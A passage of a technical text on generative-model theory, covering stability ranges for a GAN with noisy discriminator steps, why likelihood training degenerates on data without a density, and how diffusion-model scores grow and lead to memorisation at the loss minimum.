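τη² < λ < 2τ²η²/τ_G.

Learning never starts if λ is too small for all directions, and perfect recovery is unstable if λ is too large for any of them. With τ = 0.1, τ_G = 0.01 and η = 1, λ must lie between 0.1 and 2 to avoid both problems. At η = 0.1, the range is 0.001 to 0.02, and at η = 0 no value of λ works.

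Without noise, the data lie exactly in the subspace and have no density, so this case resembles the Dirac-GAN's failure, but the mechanism is different. The loss is linear in the score, so K_DD provides no damping. The damping comes from the discriminator's noisy, renormalised steps and is proportional to τ². Lowering the generator's learning rate can compensate for weak noise, but for λ = 1, τ = 0.1 and η = 0.1, the rate must be below 0.0002.

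In this model, the stability of perfect recovery can also depend on the generator's fixed assumptions. In one example, Bond and Doğan kept the strengths of the generator's hidden variables constant but rotated their directions relative to the data's. Perfect recovery became unstable beyond about 34 degrees.

These results do not carry over directly to deep networks. A quadratic discriminator detects only differences in second moments, so it cannot distinguish many distributions that look quite different.

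### Likelihood models

Training a model without an adversarial game can avoid the rotation, but data without a density cause other problems. Likelihood training, for example, makes a model's density as high as possible at the real samples. This implicitly minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Tang and Yang note is not a usable measure of error when the distributions lie on different surfaces.

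Suppose the data lie on the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and the model's density across the segment is Gaussian with standard deviation s. Every real sample has y = 0, so the average log-likelihood contains the term −log s, which grows without limit as s shrinks. If log s is the trained parameter, gradient ascent on the log-likelihood lowers it at a constant rate forever.

Reducing the model's thickness s from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the log-likelihood by log 10, or about 2.3, per sample. A thinner model can therefore score higher than a thicker one even if it distributes samples badly along the segment, as long as the bad distribution lowers the log-likelihood by less than 2.3 per sample. In the limit, a likelihood model can fit the surface and still learn the wrong distribution on it. Adding noise of standard deviation σ to the data makes σ the optimal value of s, just as instance noise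 adds damping to the Dirac-GAN.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models learn the score, the gradient of the log density of noisy data. They learn it by regression with a single loss, so the rotation seen in the Dirac-GAN cannot occur.

For data at 0 with noise of standard deviation σ, the correct score is −x/σ². If the model is −ax, the average squared error is σ²(a − 1/σ²)², and gradient descent with infinitely small steps gives

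da/dt = −2σ²(a − 1/σ²).

The error decays without oscillation, but slowly when σ is small. If we write the model as −cx/σ² and weight the loss by σ², the error in c decays at rate 2 for every noise level. This rescaling is easy, unlike rescaling thin, curved data in a GAN, because whoever trains the model chooses σ.

The correct score still grows without bound near the data. For data on a d-dimensional surface in n dimensions, the score's typical length at a small noise level σ is √(n − d)/σ. With n = 3,072, d = 40 and σ = 0.01, that is about 5,500. Stéphanovitch gives this growth as one reason scores are hard to estimate and samples can be poor.

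In theory, diffusion models can nevertheless learn distributions on surfaces at optimal rates. According to Stéphanovitch, two studies from 2024 proved this, but one of the procedures trains a number of separate networks that grows with log n, where n is now the number of samples. *Intrinsic Wasserstein Rates for Score-Based Generative Models on Smooth Manifolds* (2026) obtains the rate

n^(−(β + 1)/(d + 2β)),

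up to logarithmic factors and powers of the number of pixel values. The exponent is the same as for the WGAN of 2023, so these bounds give neither method a statistical advantage in how fast the error falls with more data. Diffusion models have the advantage in training, although the absence of rotation does not guarantee that a deep network finds the best solution of its regression problem.

Finding that solution exactly would not even be desirable. With a finite training set, the regression loss is lowest for a model that replaces each noisy image x by a weighted average of the training images xᵢ, with weights proportional to

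exp(−|x − xᵢ|²/(2σ²)).

As σ goes to zero, the nearest training image receives all the weight, and the model can generate only copies of its training images. A diffusion model that produces new images has therefore not reached the minimum of its training loss.
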